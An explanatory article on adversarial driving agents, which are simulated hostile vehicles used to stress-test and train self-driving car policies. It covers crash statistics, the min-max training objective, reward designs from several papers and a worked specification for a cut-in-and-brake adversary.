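# Adversarial driving agents: building simulated drivers that cause crashes, training self-driving cars against them, and the risks

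## What adversarial driving agents are and why they are built

An adversarial driving agent is a simulated road user, usually a car, that a computer steers to make another vehicle crash, stop or leave the road. Developers of self-driving cars use these agents to find weaknesses in driving software and to train it to handle dangers that are rare in ordinary traffic. The idea draws on earlier methods for stress-testing aircraft collision-avoidance systems and for training simulated robots while a second program pushes them off balance.

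In a made-up example, two cars travel in neighbouring lanes of a simulated motorway at 25 metres per second (90 km/h). The one behind is the ego car, the field's name for the self-driving car being tested or trained. Its driving policy is the software, usually a neural network, that turns what the ego car observes into steering, braking and acceleration. The car in front is the adversary, and its rear bumper is 12 metres ahead of the ego car's front bumper.

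At second 0 the speeds match, so the time to collision, meaning the seconds left before two vehicles touch if neither changes speed or direction, is infinite. At second 1 the adversary starts to steer into the ego car's lane. By second 2 it is fully in the lane, still 12 metres ahead, and it brakes at 6 metres per second squared. At second 3 it has slowed to 19 metres per second. If the ego car has not reacted, the gap is now 9 metres and closing at 6 metres per second, so the time to collision is 1.5 seconds. Because the adversary keeps braking, the cars hit sooner than that, at second 4. A policy that brakes at 8 metres per second squared from second 2.5 keeps the gap at 9 metres or more, but if it starts braking at second 3, the gap shrinks to zero.

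A scoring rule gives the policy a reward at each step. Suppose it gives one point for every 25 metres covered and deducts 100 for a collision. The return is the sum of the rewards over one simulated drive. An undisturbed 20-second drive has a return of 20, and the crash at second 4 has a return of 4 − 100 = −96. An ego car that brakes, lets the adversary pull away and then carries on might get a return of 14. In the simplest arrangement, the adversary's rewards are the ego car's with the sign reversed, so the crash gives the adversary a return of 96.

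### Why recorded traffic teaches little about crashes

Recordings of real driving are plentiful, but they contain very few crashes. *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), from the US road-safety agency NHTSA, gives an estimated 6,180,241 police-reported crashes over 3.294 trillion vehicle miles, or one crash per 533,000 miles. Many crashes involve more than one vehicle, so each car travels fewer miles per crash on average. Dividing the same mileage by the number of vehicles involved, listed in a summary by the US National Safety Council (NSC), gives the distance per car. The last column assumes a car that drives day and night at 30 miles per hour.

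| Kind of crash (US, 2024) | Vehicles involved | Miles per car before one such crash | Non-stop driving at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, including unreported (NSC estimate) | 23,300,000 | about 141,000 | 6.5 months |
| Police-reported (NHTSA estimate) | 10,945,000 | about 301,000 | 14 months |
| Fatal (NHTSA count) | 55,620 | about 59 million | 225 years |

These are averages for mostly human drivers, and a safer car would have to go further. The distance per death, at least, is also growing. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts the rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, down from 1.19 a year earlier.

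A large fleet can cover such distances but would still have a second problem, which Liu and Feng (2022) describe mathematically in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. A neural network learns through many small adjustments to its parameters. Training computes an adjustment for each recorded situation and applies the average. In Liu and Feng's model, the adjustments from uneventful driving average to zero, so they contain no information about safety, but individually they are not zero and add noise. Dropping these adjustments leaves the average correct and cannot increase its variance.

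If one sample in a million is dangerous, and the size of a suggestion is unrelated to whether the situation was dangerous, then keeping the uneventful samples makes the variance at least a million times larger, and reaching the same precision would take about a million times as much data. Liu and Feng defend the assumption that size and danger are unrelated mainly for the start of training, when the network's parameters are still random, so the factor of a million is better treated as an illustration than as a measurement.

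A heavy penalty for crashing does not solve this. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2019) points out that rare failures barely change an average, however badly each one scores. In the motorway example, suppose one policy never brakes for a cut-in and returns 20 in normal traffic and −96 against the adversary. Another keeps a longer distance and brakes early, and returns 19 and 14. If a cut-in happens in one drive in a million, the first policy averages 19.9999 and the second about 19, so training on average return would select the first, which is the one that crashes.

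Liu and Feng propose training on dangerous samples. They add that crashes alone are not enough, because the policy also needs near misses to learn which actions prevent a crash. They do not count the calm seconds before a crash as dangerous data. An adversary can produce both crashes and near misses on demand. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, the journal version of their argument, again traces the difficulty to the rarity of critical events.

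### Hostile driving and altered sensor readings

Papers use the word "adversarial" for at least two things. One is creating a real danger, such as a car cutting in, while the ego car perceives the road correctly. Another is falsifying what the ego car perceives while leaving the traffic unchanged.

Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, attack the ego car's observations, so the surrounding cars don't have to do anything hostile. The ego car observes its own speed and heading, plus the distance, direction and velocity of the six nearest vehicles. The adversary adds a small error δ to this observation o, and the driving policy receives o′ = o + δ. For example, a gap of 12 metres might read as 15.

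The two problems need different solutions. Fan and colleagues address false readings by constraining the policy to act similarly whether the observation is clean or altered. That constraint would not help when another car cuts in, because the observation is accurate and the policy needs a different manoeuvre. In Ma and colleagues' setup, the adversary disturbs the ego car's own steering and acceleration, by up to 20% of their maximum, on a road with no other vehicles. Strictly speaking, only an adversary that takes part in traffic is an adversarial driving agent, though much of the theory applies to all three kinds of adversary.

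### Testing a finished policy and training a new one

Engineers can use an adversary to test a finished driving policy or to train one that is still learning. In a test, the policy stays fixed, and engineers get a list of failures or an estimate of how often they occur. During training, every failure is used to update the policy's parameters, so the adversary faces a slightly different driver each time.

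The University of Michigan (2023) reported a test of the first sort. Its researchers put a real car on test tracks and surrounded it with virtual vehicles, which they had trained on traffic data to create situations that are rare on the road. The university says this makes testing thousands of times faster. According to Mcity, the university's self-driving research centre, the team removed information irrelevant to safety before training the virtual vehicles, so it applied the remedy for the curse of rarity to the vehicles doing the testing.

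Crash-seeking tests of this general type go back to adaptive stress testing, which researchers first applied to aircraft in 2015. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes the method and its use on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending mid-air collision. The simulator contains random disturbances, such as wind or the movements of other traffic, and a model assigns each a probability. The method searches for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure.

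The probability matters because it is always possible to cause some failures. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into your lane at the last moment. No driver could avoid the crash, so an engineer learns nothing about the software from finding it. A variant of the method runs two systems side by side and looks for failures that occur only in the new one.

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) applied the method to driving in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*. A simulated car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour. At every step, the search chooses how one or two pedestrians accelerate and how much error to add to the car's measurements of them, so it tests hostile movement and faulty sensing together. The search is penalized more for less likely choices. The paper compares two search methods: Monte Carlo tree search, which explores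 a branching tree of possible futures, and deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. Both found collisions, but reinforcement learning found more likely ones in fewer simulation steps. The collisions arose from a rule in the car's software that ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that their car was not a safe design, so the result supports the search method but is weak evidence about real vehicles.

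### The min-max objective

Training needs a statement of what the policy and the adversary are each trying to achieve. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), which introduces a training framework named ADV-0, gives it in the usual form:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\psi\in\Psi}\;J(\pi_\theta,\mathcal{P}_\psi),\qquad J(\pi_\theta,\mathcal{P}_\psi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,\mathcal{R}(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

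- $\pi_\theta$ is the driving policy, and $\theta$ stands for the parameters that training can change.
- $\psi$ stands for the adversary's parameters, and $\Psi$ for the range of adversaries that count as physically plausible.
- $\mathcal{P}_\psi$ describes how the traffic scene develops from one moment to the next with that adversary in it.
- $s_t$ is the state of the scene at time step $t$, $a_t$ is the ego car's action, and $\mathcal{R}(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for that step. $T$ is the last step.
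- $\gamma$ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=1$ the sum is the plain return of the motorway example.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many drives, since the same two players can produce different ones. $J$ is therefore the expected return.

The minimum in the formula is the expected return a given policy gets against its worst adversary. The maximum is taken over policies, so the best policy is the one whose worst-case return is highest. In the motorway example, the worst case is −96 for the policy that never brakes and 14 for the cautious one, so the cautious policy is best under this objective, although the other had the better plain average. The cautious policy also loses one point on every uneventful drive, which is the source of the worry about overcaution.

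*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) brought the objective to reinforcement learning for robots. The paper addressed the gap between simulation and reality. A walking robot that trains on one surface may fall on another, and nobody can list every such difference in advance. Pinto and colleagues treated these differences as extra forces on the robot and trained a second network, the adversary, to apply the forces that did the most harm. The two networks took turns learning. At each step the robot's network received the reward and the adversary received its negative, which made the game zero-sum.

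They tried this on five simulated tasks, none involving a car, with 50 trained policies per task. The tasks included a pendulum on a cart and a two-legged walker. On four tasks, policies trained this way scored higher on average than ordinarily trained ones, even with the adversary switched off at test time. On the easy pendulum task, the scores differed little. Pinto and colleagues also warned that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent success, and that very large forces make learning unstable. In driving, the set $\Psi$ has to limit the adversary's strength.

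Ma and colleagues applied the method to driving by disturbing the car's steering. When the adversary's goal was strictly opposed to the driving policy's, some policies became too conservative and others never recovered from early failures. The adversary tended to disturb the steering at full strength all the time, so the policy overfitted to that one pattern. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) still starts from the strictly opposed formulation.

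Researchers disagree about whether a driving adversary should be rewarded for lowering the ego car's return. Fan and colleagues object that the ego car's reward also depends on speed and comfort, so such an adversary may only delay the car and never expose a dangerous flaw. They reward their adversary only for collisions. The ADV-0 paper argues instead that an adversary that seeks only collisions misses failures such as stalling at a junction or leaving the road, and that the driving policy overfits to a few kinds of crash. The better choice seems to depend largely on the size of the crash penalty. In the motorway example, the ego car loses 116 points for a crash and at most 20 for a delay, so an adversary that can cause a crash will do so. Fan and colleagues' objection is strongest where the crash penalty is small or the adversary can't cause a crash.

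### Log replay and an ego car that can react

Many simulators take their traffic from recordings. In log replay, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements exactly, whatever the ego car does. This takes little compute and the movements are realistic, but a replayed car will not brake for an ego car that has departed from the recording. In the ADV-0 experiments, which used scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a trained ego car crashed in 16.8% of scenes with replayed traffic and no adversary. Some of those crashes probably happened because the replayed vehicles could not respond to the ego car.

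A more serious error is to replay the ego car as well, because an adversary then only has to cross a path known in advance. ADV-0's adversaries caused a crash in 91.1% of scenes when the ego car repeated its log. The rate was 45.8% against the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that adjusts speed to the vehicle ahead, and 40.7% against a trained policy. The crash rate for a simple hand-written adversary fell from 100% against the replayed ego car to 69.6% against the trained policy. A crash rate against a replayed ego car is therefore a poor measure of how well any policy drives.

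Training requires an ego car that can react. Reinforcement learning compares the returns of different actions, but a replayed ego car always takes the same actions. In the motorway example, it would hit the adversary at second 4 every time, so the policy would never learn that braking at second 2.5 avoids the crash.

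## Choosing which hostile behaviour to simulate

If the ego car can react, engineers first have to decide what the adversary may do to it. An adversary that has to drive legally can't do most of what hostile drivers do. A better starting point is how people threaten and obstruct each other on real roads, and how they treat driverless cars.

### What hostile drivers do

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Aggressive Driving and Road Rage* (2025) includes a survey of 3,020 US drivers aged 16 and over. Of these, 96% admitted to at least one aggressive or road-rage behaviour in the previous year. About 11% admitted to violence, which meant bumping another vehicle on purpose, forcing one off the road, following a driver to confront them, or getting out of the car to confront one.

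The table's last column gives the share of drivers who said they had done each manoeuvre in the past year, then the share who said another driver had done it to them. The aims are based on motives that drivers gave. The ego-car failures are inferences from how each manoeuvre works.

| Behaviour | Hostile driver's aim | Contact intended? | Ego-car failure it can provoke | Did it / met it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
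| Tailgating | Make the car ahead speed up or move over | No | Speeds, changes lane into too small a gap, or brakes with no room behind | 39% / 92% |
| Brake-checking (braking without cause in front of a follower) | Punish the follower or win back some distance | Usually not | Brakes too late, or so hard that the next car hits it | 42% / 56% |
| Cutting in | Get ahead or retaliate | No | Doesn't restore the gap in time, or swerves | 20% / 78% |
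| Blocking a lane change | Keep a place in the queue or control the other driver | No | Stops at the end of a slip road, or forces its way in | 28% / 72% |
| Forcing off the road | Frighten or punish | Sometimes | Steers into a barrier or another lane to avoid contact | 4% / 15% |
| Ramming | Damage the car or hurt its occupants | Yes | Doesn't move clear, or loses control after the impact | 3% / 7% |

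The survey question was about "bumping" another vehicle on purpose, so the 3% probably includes taps much milder than ramming. The 20% for cutting in covers only drivers who did it deliberately, while 78% of people believe that someone deliberately cut them off. One aggressive driver can cut off many others in a year, and people presumably under-report their own offences, but victims also have to guess at intent, and some of them will have been cut off by a driver who just didn't look.

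The ranking is more useful here than the exact percentages. Between 5 and 14 times as many drivers admitted to each of the four contact-free behaviours as to forcing a car off the road or bumping it. That is a reason to start with intimidation, meaning contact-free pressure on the ego car to yield, stop or leave its lane. However, adaptive stress testing needs a probability for each disturbance, and the survey counted drivers rather than incidents, so its figures don't show how many miles pass between brake checks.

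Intimidation can still cause crashes. Suppose the adversary follows the ego car at 25 metres per second with a gap of 5 metres, or 0.2 seconds, and the ego car brakes at 4 metres per second squared for some ordinary reason. If the adversary starts braking equally hard one second later, the gap has by then shrunk to 3 metres and is closing at 4 metres per second, so the cars collide 0.75 seconds after that. The ego car could have avoided the crash only by noticing the tailgater beforehand and leaving more room in front, so that it could brake gently.

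Science 2.0's *What Aggressive Driving Means For Automated Cars* (2023) describes a University of Warwick study of aggressive driving, which the researchers defined as anything that intentionally endangers others psychologically or physically. They asked participants in a driving simulator to recall angry memories while driving, and compared them with a control group. The angry group drove 5 km/h faster on average and made more mistakes, such as changing lanes without indicating.

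At 90 km/h, an extra 5 km/h is an increase of less than 6%, so an adversary built from those averages would be hard to tell from normal traffic. The participants were also angry about a memory, not at a particular car, so the experiment is better evidence about careless, hurried driving than about a driver who has picked a target. An engineer could use its results to make background traffic more realistic but would need other evidence to design the adversary.

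Drivers who stage crashes for insurance fraud are hostile in a different way, because they want contact but not injury. In a scheme that investigators call "swoop and squat", one car cuts in front of an accomplice, who brakes hard so that a stranger behind hits the accomplice's car and appears to be at fault. A simulator can treat this as cutting in and brake-checking again, except that the hostile drivers work together and prefer a gentle collision to a violent one.

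### Hostility towards driverless cars

A self-driving car may also meet behaviour that human drivers don't direct at each other. In 2016 the London School of Economics and the tyre maker Goodyear surveyed drivers' attitudes to the technology (12,000 people in 11 European countries, according to Discover). According to TechRadar's *Road rage drivers will bully self-driving cars, suggests study*, the more combative drivers looked forward to self-driving cars because they expected the cars to be easier to bully than human drivers.

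A later survey asked 998 drivers in China and South Korea eleven questions about bullying. Overall, they reported a stronger intention to bully machine drivers than human ones. Men and younger people reported more aggressive intentions. Attitudes to automated cars correlated only weakly with the intention to bully them, so making the cars more popular might not reduce bullying much.

Ma and Zhang (2022), in *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, suggest that anxiety may be a motive as well as opportunism. They sorted 36 drivers into aggressive, moderate and defensive groups for a web-based experiment. The aggressive and moderate drivers felt more anxious around automated cars than around human-driven ones, and were more likely to behave aggressively towards the automated cars.

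All of this rests on what people say they would do. The behaviour observed in a Dutch field test with 18 participants was milder. Drivers accepted smaller gaps when the approaching car appeared to be automated (a hidden human was driving it).

*AVs Drive More Safely* (Lott, 2026) describes a larger comparison that Yueying Chu, Peng Liu, Ying Gao and Zhigang Xu published in *Communications Engineering* in October 2026. They used existing driving data to compare how people follow automated and human-driven cars. People left shorter gaps behind automated cars than behind human-driven ones. They were also more likely to cut in front of automated cars, because those cars leave more room ahead.

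Both findings could occur without hostile drivers. The researchers' best explanation for the short gaps is that automated cars hold a steadier speed, so following them closely feels comfortable. Lott suggests frustration and possible road rage as one explanation, but one can't tell from gap lengths what a driver was feeling. The researchers also did not study overtaking, where an impatient driver on a two-lane road could do the most harm.

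Crash records give some reason to doubt that close following has made these cars easy targets. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared human drivers with the driverless cars of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, counting only crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police. Per mile, other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than into the back of human-driven cars in the same areas and years. The result covers only Waymo's driverless cars, and a fleet could be harassed often without a reportable crash.

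In July 2024, *Waymo sues California Tesla driver for hitting driverless car in San Francisco* (Yuan, 2024) reported a lawsuit over an allegedly deliberate collision. According to Jalopnik's *Waymo Is Suing 2 Alleged Vandals For Over $270,000 In Damages*, Waymo sought $45,795 in compensation plus $137,000 in punitive damages, claiming that the driver had rear-ended its robotaxi on purpose. Futurism adds that the driver allegedly hit the car a second time, got into it and later threatened a Waymo representative. The driver blamed the robotaxi in a post on X. Although these are Waymo's allegations, an engineer might want to simulate a second impact, because a policy that stops after any collision would leave the car where the attacker can hit it again.

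An older case is closer to a brake check. In 2020, police in Tempe, Arizona, arrested a former Waymo contractor who had allegedly swerved around one of the company's cars, pulled in front and braked hard. The Verge Today notes that a human safety driver was at the wheel when the Waymo ran into his car. The case therefore shows that somebody was willing to try this on a self-driving car, but not how well the software would have handled it.

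Other attackers were on foot. A second Waymo lawsuit accused someone of slashing the tyres of at least 19 robotaxis. The Los Angeles Times' *Shirtless man arrested after police say he climbed, vandalized a Waymo* (2026) reported that in July 2026 a man climbed onto a Waymo at a Los Angeles junction and tore pieces off its roof sensor. During unrest in the city the year before, people set several Waymo cars on fire, according to IBTimes Australia's *Shirtless Man Arrested After Vandalizing Waymo, Halting Traffic*. A simulated car is unsuitable for studying any of these attacks, but a simulated pedestrian who stands in the road could reproduce how they begin.

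There is better evidence that people exploit automated cars in small ways than that they attack them. For a robotaxi, frequent cut-ins at short range look like the most realistic behaviour to simulate first. A timid driving style may encourage these cut-ins, which is a separate problem that recurs when the driving policy learns from hostile traffic.

### Setting the adversary's limits

Besides choosing the hostile behaviour, engineers have to decide how many adversaries to simulate, what information the adversaries get, which laws they may break and whether they are penalised for damage to themselves.

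Using one adversary rather than several makes failures easier to explain and keeps the search small. If an adversary picks from five accelerations and three steering angles at each step, it has 15 options. Two adversaries have 225 combinations, and three have 3,375. *Interpretable Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, 2026) uses one adversary that learns to drive irrationally on a simulated motorway with several vehicles. The simulation includes adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed to the car ahead, and a standard lane-changing model.

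Some dangers can only be simulated with several adversaries. In the motorway example from the introduction, the ego car survives a cut-in by braking at 8 metres per second squared from second 2.5. If a tailgater 5 metres behind never slows down, it hits the ego car 1.1 seconds after the braking starts. The ego car can then escape only by changing lanes, which a third adversary could block. Because a group can so easily produce unavoidable crashes, it makes sense to add a second adversary only once the policy handles one.

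Designers must choose how much the adversary knows about the ego car. A hostile human can see how the car moves but not the parameters of its neural network, so an adversary given only this information finds weaknesses that a person could find. An adversary that can read the parameters may find failures faster, but some of those failures will depend on quirks of one software version and disappear with the next update.

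There is a good argument for letting the adversary practise against the policy many times, even though ordinary drivers don't get that chance with another human. Every car in a robotaxi fleet can run the same software, so someone who learns that one car always gives way knows that the others running it do too.

**Law-breaking.** Engineers who set no limit on law-breaking risk getting an adversary like Lee and colleagues' oncoming car, which swerves at the last moment. A workable compromise is to allow only offences that are part of the chosen behaviour, and only to the degree that real drivers admit to. In the AAA Foundation's survey, 58% said they had driven 15 miles per hour faster than the surrounding traffic at least once in the past year, and 18% said they had used the shoulder or median to get past a queue. Fifteen miles per hour is 6.7 metres per second, so if traffic is moving at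 25 metres per second, the adversary could drive at up to 31.7.

The simulated behaviour must also be physically possible. In the motorway example, the adversary changed lanes in one second, which simplifies the arithmetic but is too fast for a real car. Moving 3.5 metres sideways in that time, speeding up for the first half and slowing down for the second, requires a sideways acceleration of 14 metres per second squared, well beyond the grip of ordinary tyres. Over two seconds, it requires 3.5 metres per second squared, which is abrupt but possible.

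**Own damage.** In the plain zero-sum game, wrecking its own car costs the adversary nothing. That suits a ramming attack, but most hostile drivers want to get home in a working car. Engineers can subtract a cost that grows with the speed of impact:

$$G_{\text{adv}} = -G_{\text{ego}} - k\,v$$

Here $G_{\text{ego}}$ is the ego car's return, $G_{\text{adv}}$ is the adversary's, $v$ is the difference in speed between the two cars at impact in metres per second, and $k$ is the number of points deducted for each metre per second of that difference. In the motorway example, the ego car's return was −96 when it crashed and 14 when it braked in time. In the crash, the ego car was travelling at 25 metres per second and the adversary had slowed to 13, so $v$ is 12.

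With $k=0$ the adversary gets 96 for the crash. With $k=5$ it gets 36, still much better than the −14 it gets for only delaying the ego car. With $k=10$ the crash gets it −24, so it would do better to cause a delay without a crash. Delaying becomes the better choice at a $k$ of about 9. A bump at 3 metres per second would still be worthwhile at $k=10$, much as it is for an insurance fraudster.

If $k$ is too high, the adversary stops causing serious crashes in testing even when the policy is bad enough to allow them, and the engineers may mistake this for good driving. The penalty also means that the two returns no longer add up to zero, so the min-max formula doesn't describe this version of the game exactly.

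### A specification for one adversary

The adversary below imitates a driver who cuts in and brakes to retaliate for a perceived slight. The numbers are illustrative and follow on from the motorway example.

| Setting | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Cut in, then brake | Combines two common contact-free behaviours |
| Number | One adversary; the other cars react normally | Failures stay easy to explain |
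| Start | Neighbouring lane, 5 to 30 metres ahead, both cars at 25 m/s | Covers easy and hard cases |
| Information | Position and speed of vehicles within 100 metres, plus practice in earlier drives | Close to what a persistent human could learn |
| Top speed | 31.7 m/s | 15 mph above the surrounding traffic |
| Lane change | At least 2 seconds | Stays within tyre grip |
| Braking | At most 6 m/s², down to a standstill | Hard but ordinary braking |
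| Offences allowed | Not signalling, leaving too small a gap, braking without cause | They belong to the behaviour |
| Offences ruled out | Leaving the carriageway, reversing, driving against traffic | They would turn it into a different test |
| Contact | The ego car may run into the adversary's rear; the adversary may not steer into the ego car | Excludes ramming |
| Return | The ego car's return with the sign reversed, minus 5 points per m/s of impact speed | Crashes still pay, and gentler ones pay more |
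| End of drive | A collision, or 20 seconds | Matches the earlier returns |

The gap when the adversary starts braking largely determines the difficulty. Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second, the adversary brakes at 6 metres per second squared until it stops, and the ego car can brake at up to 8. With a gap of 5 metres, the ego car has to start braking within about 0.65 seconds to avoid contact. With 12 metres it has one second, and with 30 metres about 1.7 seconds. Whether a crash from 5 metres counts as avoidable depends on how quickly the reference driver reacts.

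## Building the adversary

Once engineers have decided what the adversary may do, they need to find the moves that defeat a particular driving policy. Most methods use either reinforcement learning or trajectory selection. In reinforcement learning, the adversary trains against the ego car and a reward shapes its behaviour, so the hard part is writing the reward. In trajectory selection, a model of ordinary traffic generates several ways a recorded car could have continued, and an algorithm picks a dangerous one.

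### Learning to attack from a reward

Engineers usually start with a finished driving policy and freeze its parameters. Sharif and Marijan (2021), in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving*, point out that this leaves the game with only one player. The ego car then behaves like any other part of the simulator, so standard learning algorithms can train the adversary. Over many simulated drives, the adversary comes to favour the actions, such as braking or changing lane, that led to high returns.

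The simplest reward for the adversary is the ego car's reward with the sign reversed, as in the min-max objective. It tends to produce absurd driving because it doesn't depend on how the adversary drives. In the motorway example, the adversary gets 96 for a crash at second 4 whether it cut in and braked or drove the wrong way down the motorway, so training may settle on whichever behaviour it finds first. One behaviour that is easy to find is parking across both lanes. If the ego car stops safely after 75 metres, its return is 3 and the adversary's is −3, which is much better for the adversary than the −20 it gets from an uneventful drive.

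In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025) object to the zero-sum assumption because vehicles in traffic are not fully in competition. The usual remedy is to add reward terms that describe how the adversary should drive.

### PAIN's six-part reward

Gupta, Coleman and Siegel (2020), in *Towards Safer Self-Driving Through Great PAIN (Physically Adversarial Intelligent Networks)*, built their adversary in CARLA, a simulator of city driving. The ego car has to complete a 1.4-kilometre route. The adversary starts somewhere ahead, facing the ego car, because each of them sees only through a front camera. Both choose from nine actions, which combine three options for steering with three for the pedals. The adversary's reward at each step is

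$$R = R_{\text{speed}} + R_{\text{crash}} + R_{\text{near}} - R_{\text{route}} + R_{\text{goal}} - R_{\text{steer}}$$

| Term | How the simulator computes it | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| $R_{\text{speed}}$ | Grows with speed along the lane, shrinks with speed across it, and is zero above a maximum speed | A fast, head-on approach |
| $R_{\text{crash}}$ | A bonus for hitting the ego car, a penalty for hitting anything else | Crashing into the right target |
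| $R_{\text{near}}$ | Grows as the distance to the ego car shrinks | Closing in, even before the first crash |
| $R_{\text{route}}$ | Grows with the square of the distance from a planned route, once that distance passes a threshold | Staying roughly on course |
| $R_{\text{goal}}$ | Grows as the adversary nears the ego car's starting point | Driving the length of the road |
| $R_{\text{steer}}$ | Grows with the square of the steering angle | Smooth steering |

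The reward includes a term for closeness because an untrained adversary hardly ever hits a moving car by luck. A reward for crashes alone would be zero in almost every early drive, so the adversary would have nothing to learn from. The closeness term gives it feedback after each step on whether it is getting closer to the car.

Gupta and colleagues found that without the last three terms, the adversary learned to circle in the road at top speed and block the ego car's way. The speed term explains little of this, since the rewards for driving along the lane cancel out over a full circle. The adversary presumably earned its reward by staying close and letting the ego car run into it. Each of the last three terms discourages circling, which needs constant steering, may stray from the route, and never brings the adversary nearer to its goal.

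Gupta and colleagues expected the circling adversary to hit the ego car often. But they rejected it because its drives would all look alike, and a policy trained against it would mostly learn to handle circling cars.

The final adversary hit the ego car in 22 of 100 drives when the driving policy had never encountered an adversary. It hit the car in 34 and 28 of 100 drives against two policies that had trained with it. Gupta and colleagues attribute the higher numbers to the adversary having practiced against those policies, but with only 100 drives each, the difference between 22 and 28 could easily be chance. The adversary's behavior is much closer to ramming than to intimidation, since it approaches head-on and its designers made a violent collision the top priority.

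### Rewarding crashes or bad lane-keeping

A larger bonus for crashing doesn't always produce more crashes. Sharif and Marijan compared two rewards in a framework they call MAD-ARL. Two ego cars, each with a camera-based policy, drove straight through a T-junction in CARLA while the adversary turned left. Leaving out the time index, the rewards were

$$R_{\text{collision}} = \Delta D + \tfrac{F}{10} + 5\,(C_V + C_O) + 0.05\,(I_O + I_L)$$

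$$R_{\text{offroad}} = \Delta D + \tfrac{F}{10} + 0.05\,(I_O + I_L)$$

Here $\Delta D$ is the adversary's progress towards its destination and $F$ is its forward speed. $C_V$ equals 1 when it collides with a vehicle and $C_O$ equals 1 when it collides with another object; otherwise they are 0. $I_O$ equals 1 when it is off the road and $I_L$ equals 1 when it is outside its lane. The second reward therefore increases with the adversary's own bad lane-keeping and has no term specific to the ego cars.

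The adversary trained against one of the two ego cars and then drove against both in 50 test drives. The table gives the average share of a drive that each ego car spent in error, with the first car's figure before the slash.

| Ego cars' errors | No adversary | Collision reward | Off-road reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colliding with a vehicle | 0% / 0% | 19% / 10% | 55% / 40% |
| Colliding with another object | 2% / 4% | 0% / 15% | 65% / 28% |
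| Driving off the road or out of lane | 9% / 28% | 16% / 38% | 91% / 97% |
| Seconds before the first collision | none with a vehicle | 59.7 / 28.0 | 13.8 / 14.5 |

The off-road adversary did more damage on every measure. Sharif and Marijan think its odd path disturbed the ego cars' camera images, and they report that it made the two ego cars collide with each other. Another possible reason is the reward formula, in which the off-road terms add at most 0.1 per step, while the speed term exceeds that at any forward speed above 1. So the off-road adversary earned most of its reward by driving quickly to its destination, across the path of two oncoming cars whose policies had never encountered a third car at the junction.

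The comparison is weak evidence against crash rewards in general. Both adversaries had only 101 training drives, and the collision-seeking one was still fluctuating at the end. Its test drives also stopped early after a crash, which left less time for further errors. The experiment does show that a fast, careless driver with no hostile goal can badly disrupt a driving policy. Engineers could try that driver's reward first, since it is easy to write.

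### Paying the adversary to drive well

Another option is to reward the adversary for both hostility and good driving. *Adversarial Testing with Reinforcement Learning* (Doreste, Biagiola and Tonella, 2024) tried this on a simulated two-lane motorway. The adversary starts as a copy of the ego car's policy, so it can already drive. It always begins in front of the ego car, and the drive ends if the ego car overtakes it, so it can't learn to hit the ego car from behind. Once a second it changes lane, speeds up, slows down or does nothing.

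One part of its reward is the ego car's reward for high speed and for keeping to the right-hand lane, without the penalty for collisions. The other part depends on how the two cars are moving:

- If the adversary is pulling away or matching the ego car's speed, it loses points, because no crash can follow.
- If the cars' sideways speeds differ, it loses a smaller amount. Changing lane usually lets the ego car escape, but is sometimes the only way to get in front of it.
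- If the gap is closing, it earns $1/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the distance in metres. At 12 metres that is 0.08 per step, and at 1 metre it is 0.5.

When the adversary causes a crash, it earns a bonus of one tenth of the driving reward it has collected so far. If the gap closed at every step, the bonus also includes a tenth of the reward for closing it. A crash after competent driving therefore earns more than one after reckless driving.

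The two parts conflict because braking in front of the ego car brings the crash closer but reduces the adversary's speed. Doreste and colleagues intended this conflict so that the good-driving part would penalise the extreme manoeuvres that cause unavoidable crashes.

Ten adversaries trained this way had an average crash rate of 95%, compared with 39% for a car that chose its actions at random. In one typical crash, the ego car changed lane to get past and the adversary changed lane at the same moment. In another, the adversary moved into the ego car's lane and the ego car braked too late. These crashes resemble two behaviours from the AAA Foundation's survey, blocking a lane change and cutting in.

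Two features of the experiment limit what an engineer can conclude from the 95% figure. The cars started only 0.5 to 2 metres apart at 20 to 30 metres per second, which helps to explain why even a random driver caused so many crashes. Doreste and colleagues also did not test an adversary without the good-driving part, so we can't tell how much that part contributed. The crashes seem to have been avoidable, though, because the ego car learned to prevent them in later training.

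Srinivasan and colleagues use a much simpler reward, which depends only on who crashes:

| Outcome | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|
| Only the ego car crashes | 1 |
| Both crash | 0.5 |
| Only the adversary crashes | −1 |
| Neither crashes | 0 |

The adversary gets the full reward of 1 only if the ego car hits something else, such as a third vehicle. Suppose that swerving into the ego car causes a crash 40% of the time and otherwise nothing happens. A crash that involves the adversary is worth 0.5, so the expected reward is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If squeezing the ego car towards a lorry works 25% of the time and leaves the adversary unharmed, the expected reward is 0.25, so the adversary would learn to squeeze. It would still ram the ego car if it found nothing better, since 0.5 is more than 0.

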